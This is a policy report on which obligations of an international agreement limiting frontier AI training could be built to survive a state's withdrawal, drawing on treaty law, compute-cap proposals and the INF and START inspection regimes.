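# Which obligations of an international AI agreement could be designed to survive withdrawal

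## What it means for a treaty duty to outlast membership

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would restrict how its members train the most capable models and let outsiders check that they comply. It would probably also let members leave, as many treaties do. A state that left would keep the specialised chips in its data centres, the models it had trained as a member, and what its engineers and officials had learned, including how the inspectors work. What would it still owe the other members?

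Under ordinary treaty law, few duties outlast membership. Negotiators can change that with a survival clause, a provision that keeps stated duties binding on a state after its withdrawal takes effect. Investment lawyers also call this a sunset clause, and the one in the Energy Charter Treaty runs for twenty years. The tail is the period after withdrawal takes effect during which such a duty binds. No AI agreement known to be in force contains a survival clause, so anyone designing one has to rely on evidence from treaties on missiles, nuclear material and foreign investment.

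An agreement limiting AI does not look close either. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty founding an intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to the US Treasury Secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met again in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the same trip, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*,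 2026). Britain hopes to broker a global AI agreement when it holds the presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). The UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended in late November with a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

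### What an agreement limiting AI would regulate

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a detailed design. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

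The proposed agreement works mainly by limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. It sets two compute thresholds. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are forbidden, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require the coalition's approval and monitoring. Smaller runs are unrestricted. These limits are strict enough that they would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

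Nobody can see a FLOP count from outside a building, so the agreement has to focus on the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and gather nearly all of them into monitored facilities. This report calls these facilities declared data centres, meaning computing sites that a member has reported to the agreement's verifiers (the inspectors or technical body entitled to check compliance). The verifiers must first determine whether the chips there are running existing models or training new ones. Initially this probably requires inspectors with continuing physical access, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some visits.

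Outside the declared sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, which is a reasonable assumption, a hidden cluster of the largest permitted size could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about five years.

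Limiting compute is not enough, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. This is called algorithmic progress, and Scher and colleagues take its historical rate to be a threefold reduction in the compute needed each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^24 FLOP at signing would take about 10^23 two years later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap on compute and points out that the cap alone would not pause AI development, since data and algorithms would keep improving. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research into training methods, and would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

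This matters for withdrawal because the design leaves the chips in existence. On the same assumption about speed, a state that withdrew with 10,000 H100-equivalents in its declared data centres could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about three days, if it could run them as one cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a defecting state could move quickly. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might make rebuilding take a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the chips for the safe use of existing models and rely on strong verification backed by a willingness to enforce. That reliance is easier to justify while inspectors still have access.

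### The default rule and four kinds of duty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 70, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it from the date the withdrawal takes effect, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. Withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the parties had already created by carrying out the treaty.

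The words "unless the treaty otherwise provides" make a survival clause possible. But a former member can have obligations for several reasons, and those that come from another rule are easily attributed to the clause. Dates help distinguish them. An imaginary state announces on 1 January 2030 that it is withdrawing from an agreement that requires six months' notice and has a three-year survival clause. Its withdrawal takes effect on 1 July 2030, and the survival period runs to the end of June 2033.

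From January to July, the withdrawing state is in the notice period, the time between announcing withdrawal and its taking effect. It is still a full member, so the thresholds and inspections apply without a survival clause. The treaty sets the length of this period, and Finke suggests four months for an AI agreement. If a treaty has no exit provision, the *Vienna Convention* allows withdrawal only where the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires at least twelve months' notice. A state may also revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, which gives the other members a chance to negotiate for it to stay.

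Now suppose the same state had secretly carried out a forbidden training run in 2029. Because the breach happened while the duty was in force, the state remains answerable for it after leaving, whether in 2031 or 2035. This is an accrued liability. It covers only breaches committed before withdrawal took effect, so it gives nobody a right to object to a run that starts in August 2030.

The boundary can be unclear. Suppose verifiers approved a training run in 2029 on condition that the finished model never left a declared data centre. After the state withdraws, a competent lawyer could argue either that the condition is a "legal situation" the parties had already created, which Article 70 preserves, or that it is a duty to keep performing the treaty, which Article 70 ends. It would be unwise to let control of a dangerous model depend on how that dispute is resolved, and a one-sentence survival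 clause can settle it in advance.

The survival clause adds a duty about future conduct. If our state turns inspectors away in March 2031, it commits a new breach even though it is no longer a member. The same refusal in July 2033 would be lawful.

Under Article 43 of the *Vienna Convention*, a state that leaves a treaty must still fulfil any obligation in it that also binds the state independently under international law. That obligation might come from a second treaty or from custom, the body of rules that states generally follow and accept as law. Article 38 recognises that a treaty rule can become custom and so bind states outside the treaty. A broad principle about human control of weapons might eventually become custom, but a figure like 10^24 FLOP almost certainly would not, because custom grows out of settled practice and the figure would need revising every year or two to keep its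 meaning.

### What the drafter has to decide

Nearly every phrase in this invented clause reflects a choice that drafters could make differently: *For three years after its withdrawal takes effect, a state shall admit the agreement's inspectors to every data centre it declared before giving notice.*

A duty to admit inspectors after withdrawal depends on there still being inspectors to admit, with a budget, trained staff and visas. A duty to keep training records requires less of everyone. A state can comply with a duty not to run or copy a certain model by doing nothing, but outsiders will struggle to confirm that it has complied. Drafters should expect to choose only some duties to survive. Ordinarily a state has to withdraw from a treaty as a whole, so a survival clause in effect turns a complete exit into a partial one. If every duty survived, the right to withdraw would be worth little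 until the survival period ended, and cautious governments might not join.

The drafter also has to decide which objects a surviving duty covers. The invented clause attaches to buildings, so a leaving state could comply fully by moving its chips to a new site and letting inspectors visit the empty old one. Attaching the duty to the chips closes that gap, but verifiers then have to track the chips as they move. Models are harder to cover because they are files, which can be copied and modified. This report uses "covered model" for a model that a surviving duty restricts because the state trained it while a member. The drafter has to say whether copies and modified descendants also count. The design by Scher and colleagues concentrates on preventing dangerous training, and they note that controlling the use of an existing model would take more invasive measures. A survival clause for models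 may therefore need powers that the agreement never had over its members.

The drafter also has to set a closing date for the list of objects that the surviving duty covers. The wording "before giving notice" stops a state from announcing its departure and then declaring nothing more, but it exempts anything built during the notice period, while the state was still a full member. Closing the list when withdrawal takes effect would cover those sites, provided the state reports them.

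The leaving state might owe the duty to each remaining member, to the organisation that runs the inspections, or to both. This determines who can complain if the state breaches it. It also matters for countries that join during the tail, which had no treaty relations with the leaving state while it was a member. After withdrawal the state is an outsider, and under the *Vienna Convention* a treaty cannot impose obligations on outsiders without their consent. The survival clause meets this requirement because the state consented when it joined. The invented clause does not cover what the other members owe in return. A state that must open its data centres but may no longer inspect anyone else's has a grievance from the first day, and will at least want the inspectors to keep what they see confidential.

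How long a duty should last after withdrawal depends on how quickly the thing it covers loses importance, which differs for a building, a model and a logbook. The drafters must also choose when that period starts, which affects when the duty ends. Three years from the date withdrawal takes effect would bind our imaginary state until the end of June 2033. Three years from notice would bind it only until the end of 2032, because the first six months overlap with the notice period, when it is bound anyway. With a one-year notice period, the overlap would take up a third of the three years.

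A state may also try to end its surviving duties early. Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention* lets a party end or withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks an AI agreement might meet these conditions if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A leaving state would surely make the same argument against its surviving duties. Drafters can weaken that argument by stating in the treaty that the parties foresee algorithmic progress and competition from outsiders.

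A drafter who wants a ruling on such arguments while the duty still matters has to name a tribunal in the treaty, make its decisions binding, and give it weeks to decide. The usual response to a serious breach, in which the other parties suspend or terminate the treaty towards the offender, is little threat to a state that has already left. If the parties disagree about whether a ground like Article 62 applies, the *Vienna Convention* gives them twelve months from the first objection to find a solution. After that, either side can ask for a conciliation commission, whose members may take about four months to appoint and which then has a year to report. Its report is only a recommendation, and the United States, which has never ratified the Convention, would not be bound to follow this procedure. The process can take about 28 months, which is most of the term of a duty that lasts three years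 after withdrawal. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, that requirement would fall about thirteenfold in the meantime.

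## What proposals for AI agreements say about leaving

A 2023 draft treaty, a 2024 European convention and a 2026 research paper all set terms for leaving an AI agreement. They require three to six months' notice, and none of them imposes any obligation after the notice period ends. Whether notice alone is enough depends on how those periods were chosen and what the other members could do in that time.

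### The Council of Europe's convention and a draft compute cap

The Council of Europe opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit AI training. Article 35 lets a party denounce (withdraw from) the convention at any time without giving reasons. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month period, which starts when the Council's Secretary General receives the notice. If the notice arrives on 10 January, the three months end on 10 April and the state leaves on 1 May.

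Article 35 names no surviving duty, so the default rule of the *Vienna Convention* applies and the state remains responsible only for what it did as a member. Each party owes a first report on its implementation within two years of joining. A state that gave notice after eighteen months would be out by month twenty-two and could leave without filing one. The lack of surviving duties is tolerable in a convention whose parties mostly promise to maintain domestic safeguards, since national laws usually stay in force until repealed. National law gives a compute limit less protection, because a government that wants to leave probably wants a training run that the limit forbids.

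*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty much closer to the agreement that Scher and colleagues describe. Members would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Article XIII lets a state withdraw if it decides, as the sole judge, that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must describe those events in a notice to the UN Secretary-General, and its withdrawal takes effect six months after the notice arrives.

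No obligation survives withdrawal here either, and the gap is more serious. Miotti's ban covers possession and use of a forbidden system as well as its development, so a forbidden model becomes legal to own and run the day after a state's membership ends. Members promise only to negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators and an agency to verify compliance, and the treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, whether or not either exists. A state could therefore leave early on, when the other members would have six months' notice but no inspectors to send.

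### Finke's five years and four months

Finke proposes a five-year agreement between the NATO countries and China. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the compute limit. If the members cannot agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Any member may withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

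The four-month notice period is based on a hypothetical emergency. A country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Members need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run, and takes construction times from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, while the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four. If the outsider also built in four months, a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement by the time the outsider could switch on its machines.

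The figure is therefore the longest delay a worried member could safely accept, and it does not depend on how long verifiers need to finish their work.

The notice period also depends heavily on where the limit is set. Under the 10^24 FLOP cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, an outsider with 1,000 H100s would finish the largest permitted run in about 29 days, at the chip speed assumed earlier. Those chips draw under two megawatts and might fit in an existing building. Finke's reasoning would then give a notice period of weeks. Finke acknowledges that construction times could shrink if the agreement restricts smaller sites, and that the calculation assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. Members who could track chip sales would see the danger sooner and could accept a longer notice period.

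If there were no such outsider, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the controversy over withdrawals from later treaties. The naval treaty is an awkward precedent because, although it bound its members for about fourteen years, it included a provision for leaving, which Japan used.

If the agreement had no exit clause, whether a party could leave would depend on the *Vienna Convention*'s test of what the parties intended and what the treaty's nature implies. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes that test as a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the UN's International Law Commission, listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely if they had no exit clause, but the drafters disagreed about his list and the final text omits it. States have since announced their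 departure from treaties with no exit clause, and some have ignored the twelve months' notice that the *Vienna Convention* requires. A government determined to leave an AI agreement with no exit clause could argue that it was allowed to, and the other parties would have no agreed timetable to hold it to.

### How four months compares with other treaties

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed notice periods in 86 international agreements. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of these, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice. The paper also found longer notice periods where members have strong incentives to cheat, which political scientists call an enforcement problem. Later work by Koremenos, cited in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019), found the same. It also found that treaties with a commitment problem, where a government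 may later be tempted to break its own promises, more often have a long waiting period after entry into force during which nobody can leave.

An AI agreement would have both problems. Each member would gain by training while the others hold back, and a new government may not share its predecessor's fears. If an AI agreement followed the pattern, it would also have a long notice period and a waiting period, but Finke proposes neither. The pattern describes only what negotiators wrote down, so it is not evidence that the longer periods held any agreement together.

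Comparison with arms control makes four months look more ordinary. Finke surveys treaties on weapons and the environment, with these exit terms:

| Treaty | Duration or lock-in | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | No exit for about 14 years | 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, now indefinite | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months |
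| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months |
| Ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No exit for 4 years | 1 year |
| START (1991) | 15 years, extendable by 5 | 6 months |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No exit for 3 years | 1 year |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 1 year, longer in wartime |

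Finke gives the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets three. Most of the security treaties require shorter notice than the environmental ones, although cheating on a security treaty is more dangerous. The security treaties allow withdrawal as an emergency measure, and a government that believes its survival is at stake will not wait a year.

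The Washington Naval Treaty and the nuclear ban treaty are exceptions, and the ban treaty's wartime rule is the nearest thing in the survey to a survival clause. If a withdrawing state is party to an armed conflict when its twelve-month notice period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. This in effect extends the notice period, keeping every duty in force for an unpredictable time, whereas a survival clause keeps chosen duties for a stated period. Drafters of an AI agreement could adopt a similar rule, for example by delaying a withdrawal while verifiers have an open inquiry into an undeclared data centre. The ban treaty's rule is untested, however, since no state has withdrawn from the treaty and no nuclear-armed state has signed it. A similar rule in an AI agreement would also conflict with Finke's reason for allowing withdrawal, because it would keep a member bound during the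 emergency that withdrawal was meant for.

Finke discusses notice and expiry but proposes no duties that would survive withdrawal. Finke also leaves aside how the remaining parties should respond to a withdrawal they consider illegitimate, as many states consider North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A survival clause would be hard to fit into this design because the agreement has a five-year term. Suppose a state's withdrawal takes effect after four years and its obligations survive for three more. If the agreement expires on schedule, that state must keep admitting inspectors for two years after the remaining members have stopped. Hardly any government would accept that. Either the surviving obligations must end when the agreement does, or the same obligations must bind everyone for a period after expiry. The second option would also cover a state that never withdraws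 but refuses to extend the agreement. Finke points out that developers who expect no renewal could spend the end of the term preparing to speed up.

### What verifiers could do in four months

The verifiers keep all their powers throughout the notice period. Their most useful task would be a closing inventory, in which they count the chips at every declared data centre, compare the totals with earlier declarations, copy the training logs and list the models that exist. Whether they could finish in four months depends on staffing. If the state has 60 declared sites and a team needs five working days at each, the job takes 300 team-days. Four months contain about 87 working days, so four teams could do it. An agency with inspectors in reserve would manage, but one that first had to recruit them and get them visas might not.

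The other members could also use the time to change the leaving state's mind, though four months looks short for that. In a case that Helfer discusses, South Africa gave notice on 19 October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, which requires a year's notice. A South African court then ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice on 7 March 2017. With a four-month notice period, South Africa would have left on 19 February, before it revoked the notice, and would have had to apply to rejoin.

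The closing inventory shows where the chips were on the last day of membership, but a month later the verifiers cannot tell whether the state has moved them, linked them into one cluster or begun a training run. The leaving state also chooses when to give notice, so it can prepare its data and code in advance and immediately start the three-day run that 10,000 H100s make possible. If a defector reveals in the following year that the state cheated while it was a member, the state is still liable, but nobody has a right to enter the building or demand the logs.

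Meanwhile, the limit still binds every member that stayed. A member that takes two weeks to decide to follow the first is released two weeks later. In that time, those 10,000 chips can perform about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, enough for nearly five runs at the cap. Drafters could remove this head start without making any duty survive withdrawal, by letting other members give a matching notice that takes effect on the same date.

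They cannot restore the verifiers' view that way. A longer notice period would, but it would also keep the compute limit in force for longer, which is unworkable in the emergency Finke describes. Duties that survive withdrawal can keep verification going after the compute limit ends. A state racing an outsider cannot wait a year before it trains, but it can train while inspectors watch, and it can keep its logs. Those duties would reduce its secrecy and cause some inconvenience, but they would delay it very little. Finke's case for a short notice period is therefore compatible with a much longer duty to admit inspectors or preserve records. It is harder to reconcile with a surviving limit on covered models, which could take away tools the state wanted for the race.

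### Whether heavy exit terms keep states from joining

One objection to a survival clause is that it would lead governments to decline to sign. Finke argues that a government's view of AI is likely to change faster than its view of most other subjects, so it will want a plausible way out. A member is more likely to break the rules of an agreement that takes too much of its sovereignty. That would be worse than withdrawal, which at least gives the other members warning.

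States like to have a way out of their agreements. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a sample of international agreements. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, no limited duration and no escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend a duty. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, offers an explanation of why agreements among many states tend to be easier to leave than agreements between two. An AI agreement intended for wide membership would face the same pressure to make leaving easy.

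The evidence on how the length of notice affects signing is mixed. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) covers 619 environmental agreements. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign were about ten times higher if the agreement required more than twelve months' notice than if it required exactly twelve. With less than twelve months, the odds were about a sixth as high as with exactly twelve. Long notice may appeal to states because it protects them from the sudden departure of others, and duties that survive withdrawal might reassure them in the same way. But only about 2 per cent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, required such long notice, and the effect was reversed in the data for 1994 to 2004. The study gives little support to the claim that strict exit terms deter states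 from signing, and not much more to the claim that they encourage it.

Two other results from Peacock and colleagues may matter more for a survival clause. The odds of signing were about 85 per cent lower where an agreement allowed sanctions for non-compliance, and they fell by about 42 per cent with each step up a four-point scale of authority given to the treaty's institutions. A duty to admit inspectors after withdrawal requires an institution with real authority over a former member, so it might deter governments from signing even if the duty lasted only a short time.

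Governments also want different terms for different partners. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) coded the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties and calculated how long each would bind a state that gave notice the day after ratification. When the capital-exporting country was a democracy, treaties with less democratic partners bound both sides for longer. They suggest that democracies prefer an easy exit because they expect their own policies to change, but accept a harder one to bind a partner they do not trust. They found no such effect when the exporter was an autocracy.

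In an AI agreement, the United States might likewise want China's obligations to last long after withdrawal, and would have to accept the same for its own. But in investment treaties, capital exporters had most of the bargaining power, and importing countries accepted strict terms because they were competing for foreign investment. Neither the United States nor China has that kind of power over the other, so both would have to find long-lasting obligations worthwhile, or the more reluctant side would have to get something else it wanted in return.

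## Inspections after missiles were destroyed: the INF and START treaties

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Neither state could dictate terms to the other, yet each agreed to let the other's inspectors search its missile bases after the missiles were gone. They finished destroying the missiles in May 1991 and continued inspecting each other until May 2001.

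The last ten years of INF inspections resemble the period a survival clause would cover, except that neither side had withdrawn. The ban still applied to both sides, each could still inspect the other, and either could have ended the treaty on six months' notice. The same is true of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which allowed inspectors to return to closed bases. Drafters can learn from the two treaties how to write a long inspection duty and what it takes to run one, but not whether a state would keep admitting inspectors after withdrawing.

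### The thirteen-year schedule

The right to inspect comes from Article XI of the INF Treaty, in the text that the Reagan Library (1987) publishes. In the first three months, inspectors could visit the declared bases and support sites to check each side's opening figures. They then watched the destruction of the missiles, and when a base closed they had 60 days to confirm that it was empty. A closed base still remained open to inspectors. For 13 years after the treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, each side could make short-notice visits to working and former bases alike, within a yearly quota that fell twice:

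| Period | Visits a year | Total for each side |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 to May 1991 | 20 | 60 |
| June 1991 to May 1996 | 15 | 75 |
| June 1996 to May 2001 | 10 | 50 |

The first cut came at the deadline for destroying the last missiles. About two thirds of the 185 visits were therefore available after that deadline, when no missiles should have remained. The treaty gives no reason for the second cut.

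The treaty grants the quotas "per calendar year", although the periods run from June to May. Read literally, this could have allowed 80 visits in the first three-year period, which touches four calendar years. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 20 for each year of the treaty, which gives 60. An agreement that copies this wording should avoid the flaw.

The Soviet side declared 133 facilities and the American side 31. If American inspectors had chosen ten different Soviet sites at random in each of the last five years, each site would have had a 7.5 per cent chance of a visit in any one year and about a one in three chance over the five years. If a hidden force had been spread across five of the sites, inspectors would have had about an 86 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them in that time. Missile factories and a few other sites fell outside the quota, so the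 actual chances were slightly higher. Ten visits a year were a reasonable check on a large, lasting violation but a poor check on a brief one at a single site.

### What inspectors could see

The inspecting side announced a visit at least 16 hours before its team landed, naming only the airport. The team leader named the site between four and 24 hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could stay for 24 hours, or 32 if their escorts agreed.

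They could search the whole site, including any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher. They could only look at smaller objects from outside, which protected the host's unrelated secrets. (Size would offer no such dividing line for AI models.)

At a former base, the host did more of the work. Its staff took all the measurements, at the inspectors' request. If a covered object was large enough to be a missile, they had to show that it was not one, for example by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object. The escorts took any photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print. Both sides signed the report.

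A host could have obstructed an inspection at several points, since it had to approve the flight plan, meet the aircraft, examine the equipment and provide transport. But under the treaty, an inspection prevented by circumstances beyond the parties' control did not count against the quota, so a host could not use up the quota by inventing such circumstances.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and it went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. Occasional visits were not enough to verify that the factory had stopped making SS-20s, so Article XI let the Americans station monitors outside it for 13 years to check what came out.

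Anything large enough to hold an SS-20 had to leave through a single gate, which had one road and one railway line. The monitors could weigh and measure each vehicle, look inside the large ones, and scan sealed canisters with imaging equipment. Eight times a year they could require the host to open a canister, though the missile had to stay inside. With permission, they could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, but only for leisure.

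The United States had no plant that posed the same problem, so the Soviet Union received the right to monitor a former Pershing II factory at Magna, Utah. Each post housed up to 30 inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet team had much less to discover than the American one, but its presence made the arrangement mutual, which both governments took seriously. Equal treatment of the two teams was a significant issue from the first weeks, according to the Federation's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Disputes from both posts were also a major topic in the first 18 months of the Special Verification Commission, the joint body that handled compliance questions.

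Both sides would also lose the monitoring right if, after the treaty's second year, neither assembled any missiles of the kind made at Votkinsk for 12 months in a row. The right would return if assembly resumed. Because production at Votkinsk continued, the Soviet monitors could also stay in Utah. Drafters of a survival clause could use the same kind of condition to end a duty early once the activity it covers has stopped.

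### How many inspections, and at what cost

The State Department counted 851 inspections by the United States over the 13 years and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. A Russian general gave figures of 770 and 440 in Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001), four weeks before the inspections ended. The two governments may have classified some visits differently.

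On either count, short-notice visits were a small part of the American total, since 185 visits could make up only about 22 per cent of the 851 inspections. The rest mostly checked the opening figures, the destruction of missiles and the closure of bases, and that work was heaviest at the start. More than 230 inspections took place in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Returning to empty bases took much less effort than supervising the destruction of missiles.

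The American agency that conducted and hosted the inspections began with 40 people and grew to 250 as further treaties added to its work. Under the treaty, the host paid to feed, house and transport short-notice teams, while the inspecting side paid for its own aircraft fuel and for nearly everything at a permanent inspection post at a site's gate, including concrete, electricity and telephone lines. The Congressional Budget Office expected the arms accords of the period to save more than compliance and inspection cost, because cuts in forces could eventually reduce American defence spending by at least $9 billion a year. Inspections after a withdrawal would have no such saving to offset their cost, since the state that left might be building up rather than cutting.

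Inspections continued without interruption when the Soviet Union broke up. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took over its active duties under the treaty. All four wanted the arrangement to continue, but the remaining members of an AI agreement could not assume the same of a state that had chosen to leave.

### The end of inspections in 2001 and of the treaty in 2019

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001 because the INF Treaty allowed them for only 13 years. The ban on the missiles had no end date. Both sides still had to report changes in their data, as The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* explains, and either could still call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission. The treaty's limits thus outlasted its inspections, the reverse of what a survival clause for inspections would do.

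From at least 2013 until it withdrew from the INF Treaty, the United States raised concerns about Russian violations, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The dispute came to centre on a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and Russia objected in turn to American Mk-41 launchers in Romania. By July 2018 several analysts had suggested one-time inspections of both, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018). Both states were still parties to the treaty, but neither had a right to demand such an inspection, so they would have had to negotiate a new arrangement.

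Inspectors might have missed a new cruise missile even if the inspection period had been longer. The monitors at Votkinsk were looking for ballistic missiles, and the short-notice teams could visit only listed sites, so neither would have found a cruise missile kept anywhere else.

The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the INF Treaty in August. Article XV, which governs withdrawal, contains no duty that continues afterwards, and the protocol on inspections applied only "as long as the Treaty remains in force". From August, neither side could demand data from the other or convene the Commission. Inspection rights had already lapsed 18 years earlier, but the withdrawal ended the ban on missiles, and 16 days later the United States flight-tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had forbidden.

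States remained responsible for breaches committed before withdrawal, but the INF Treaty named no court to rule on them. The provisions closest to a survival clause applied to the inspectors personally and gave no access to sites. After their assignments ended, inspectors still had to keep what they had learned confidential and still had immunity for their official acts.

### START I and the expiry of December 2009

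START I gave inspectors a lasting right to revisit closed bases. When a state declared that it had eliminated a facility, the other side had 60 days to make a close-out inspection, after which the site became a "formerly declared facility". Each side could make three short-notice visits a year to these sites, with no more than two to any one site, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. This quota never fell. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before landing and named the site four to 24 hours after landing.

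START I also forbade work on strategic weapons at a closed site unless the state redeclared the site as a new facility, according to the text published by the US State Department. Each new facility received its own inspection within 60 days. The START list of sites could therefore grow, while the INF list was almost completely frozen. Under the INF treaty, neither side could add or move a missile base. Freezing the list makes sense under a total ban, because a missile found off the list is already a violation. START I only limited weapons, so both sides needed to be able to open and close bases.

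All these rights ended when the treaty expired on 5 December 2009. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Russians Make History as START Draws to End* describes Russian inspectors' last check of warheads at the Wyoming base that autumn. Negotiators worked for weeks on a legally binding "bridging mechanism" to preserve some inspections until a new treaty was ready, but The Washington Times (2009) reported that they missed the deadline. The two governments instead promised to continue "in the spirit" of START, which American officials conceded had no legal force. Senator Richard Lugar had sponsored a bill requiring the White House to negotiate to keep certain inspections, but even if passed, it could not have required Russia to admit inspectors.

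The American monitors at Votkinsk stayed after 2001 because START I also allowed monitoring there. The last 20 left on 4 December 2009. Accounts of the reason differ. Three days earlier, The Washington Times (2009) reported that Barack Obama's administration had decided not to seek an extension and had signed documents on 20 October to close the post. Democrats said a deal made under George W. Bush had left them no choice, but Bush's former head of verification denied this. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) cites reports that Washington had pushed to stay and Moscow had refused. On either account, the Americans had no right to remain. If the treaty had let the monitors stay for two years after it expired, whichever government wanted them gone would have had to negotiate their departure.

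The gap in inspections lasted 14 months, until START's successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011. It is hard to show that the gap did much harm. Both arsenals were already well below START's limits, as NTI notes, and Brookings' *The End of START* called the loss of a reliable count of Russia's mobile missiles "probably a soluble problem". But Russian news agencies had quoted the head of the country's missile forces as saying that Russia would begin deploying a new missile, the RS-24, once the treaty expired, so the monitors left just as their count would have become more informative. Verifiers of an AI agreement would face the same problem if their access to data centres ended on the same day as a compute limit.

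### What a survival clause could borrow

The fixed end date is the easiest feature to copy, because it takes effect without anyone's cooperation. It also lets a government know, before signing, the longest it could remain bound after leaving. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended long before its ban on missiles did, which suggests that the end date should depend on how long the danger is likely to last.

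A closed list of sites requires little cooperation from a withdrawing state if the members complete it before that state leaves. Under the INF Treaty, both sides held the same list, with agreed boundaries for each site, so neither could later dispute which buildings it covered. Keeping the list current was harder, because the treaty required new data every six months and a state that had withdrawn might stop sending it. Some INF sites were in allied countries, whose governments had to agree to inspections separately. A survival clause that covered sites abroad would need the host governments' consent to last as long as the duty to allow inspections.

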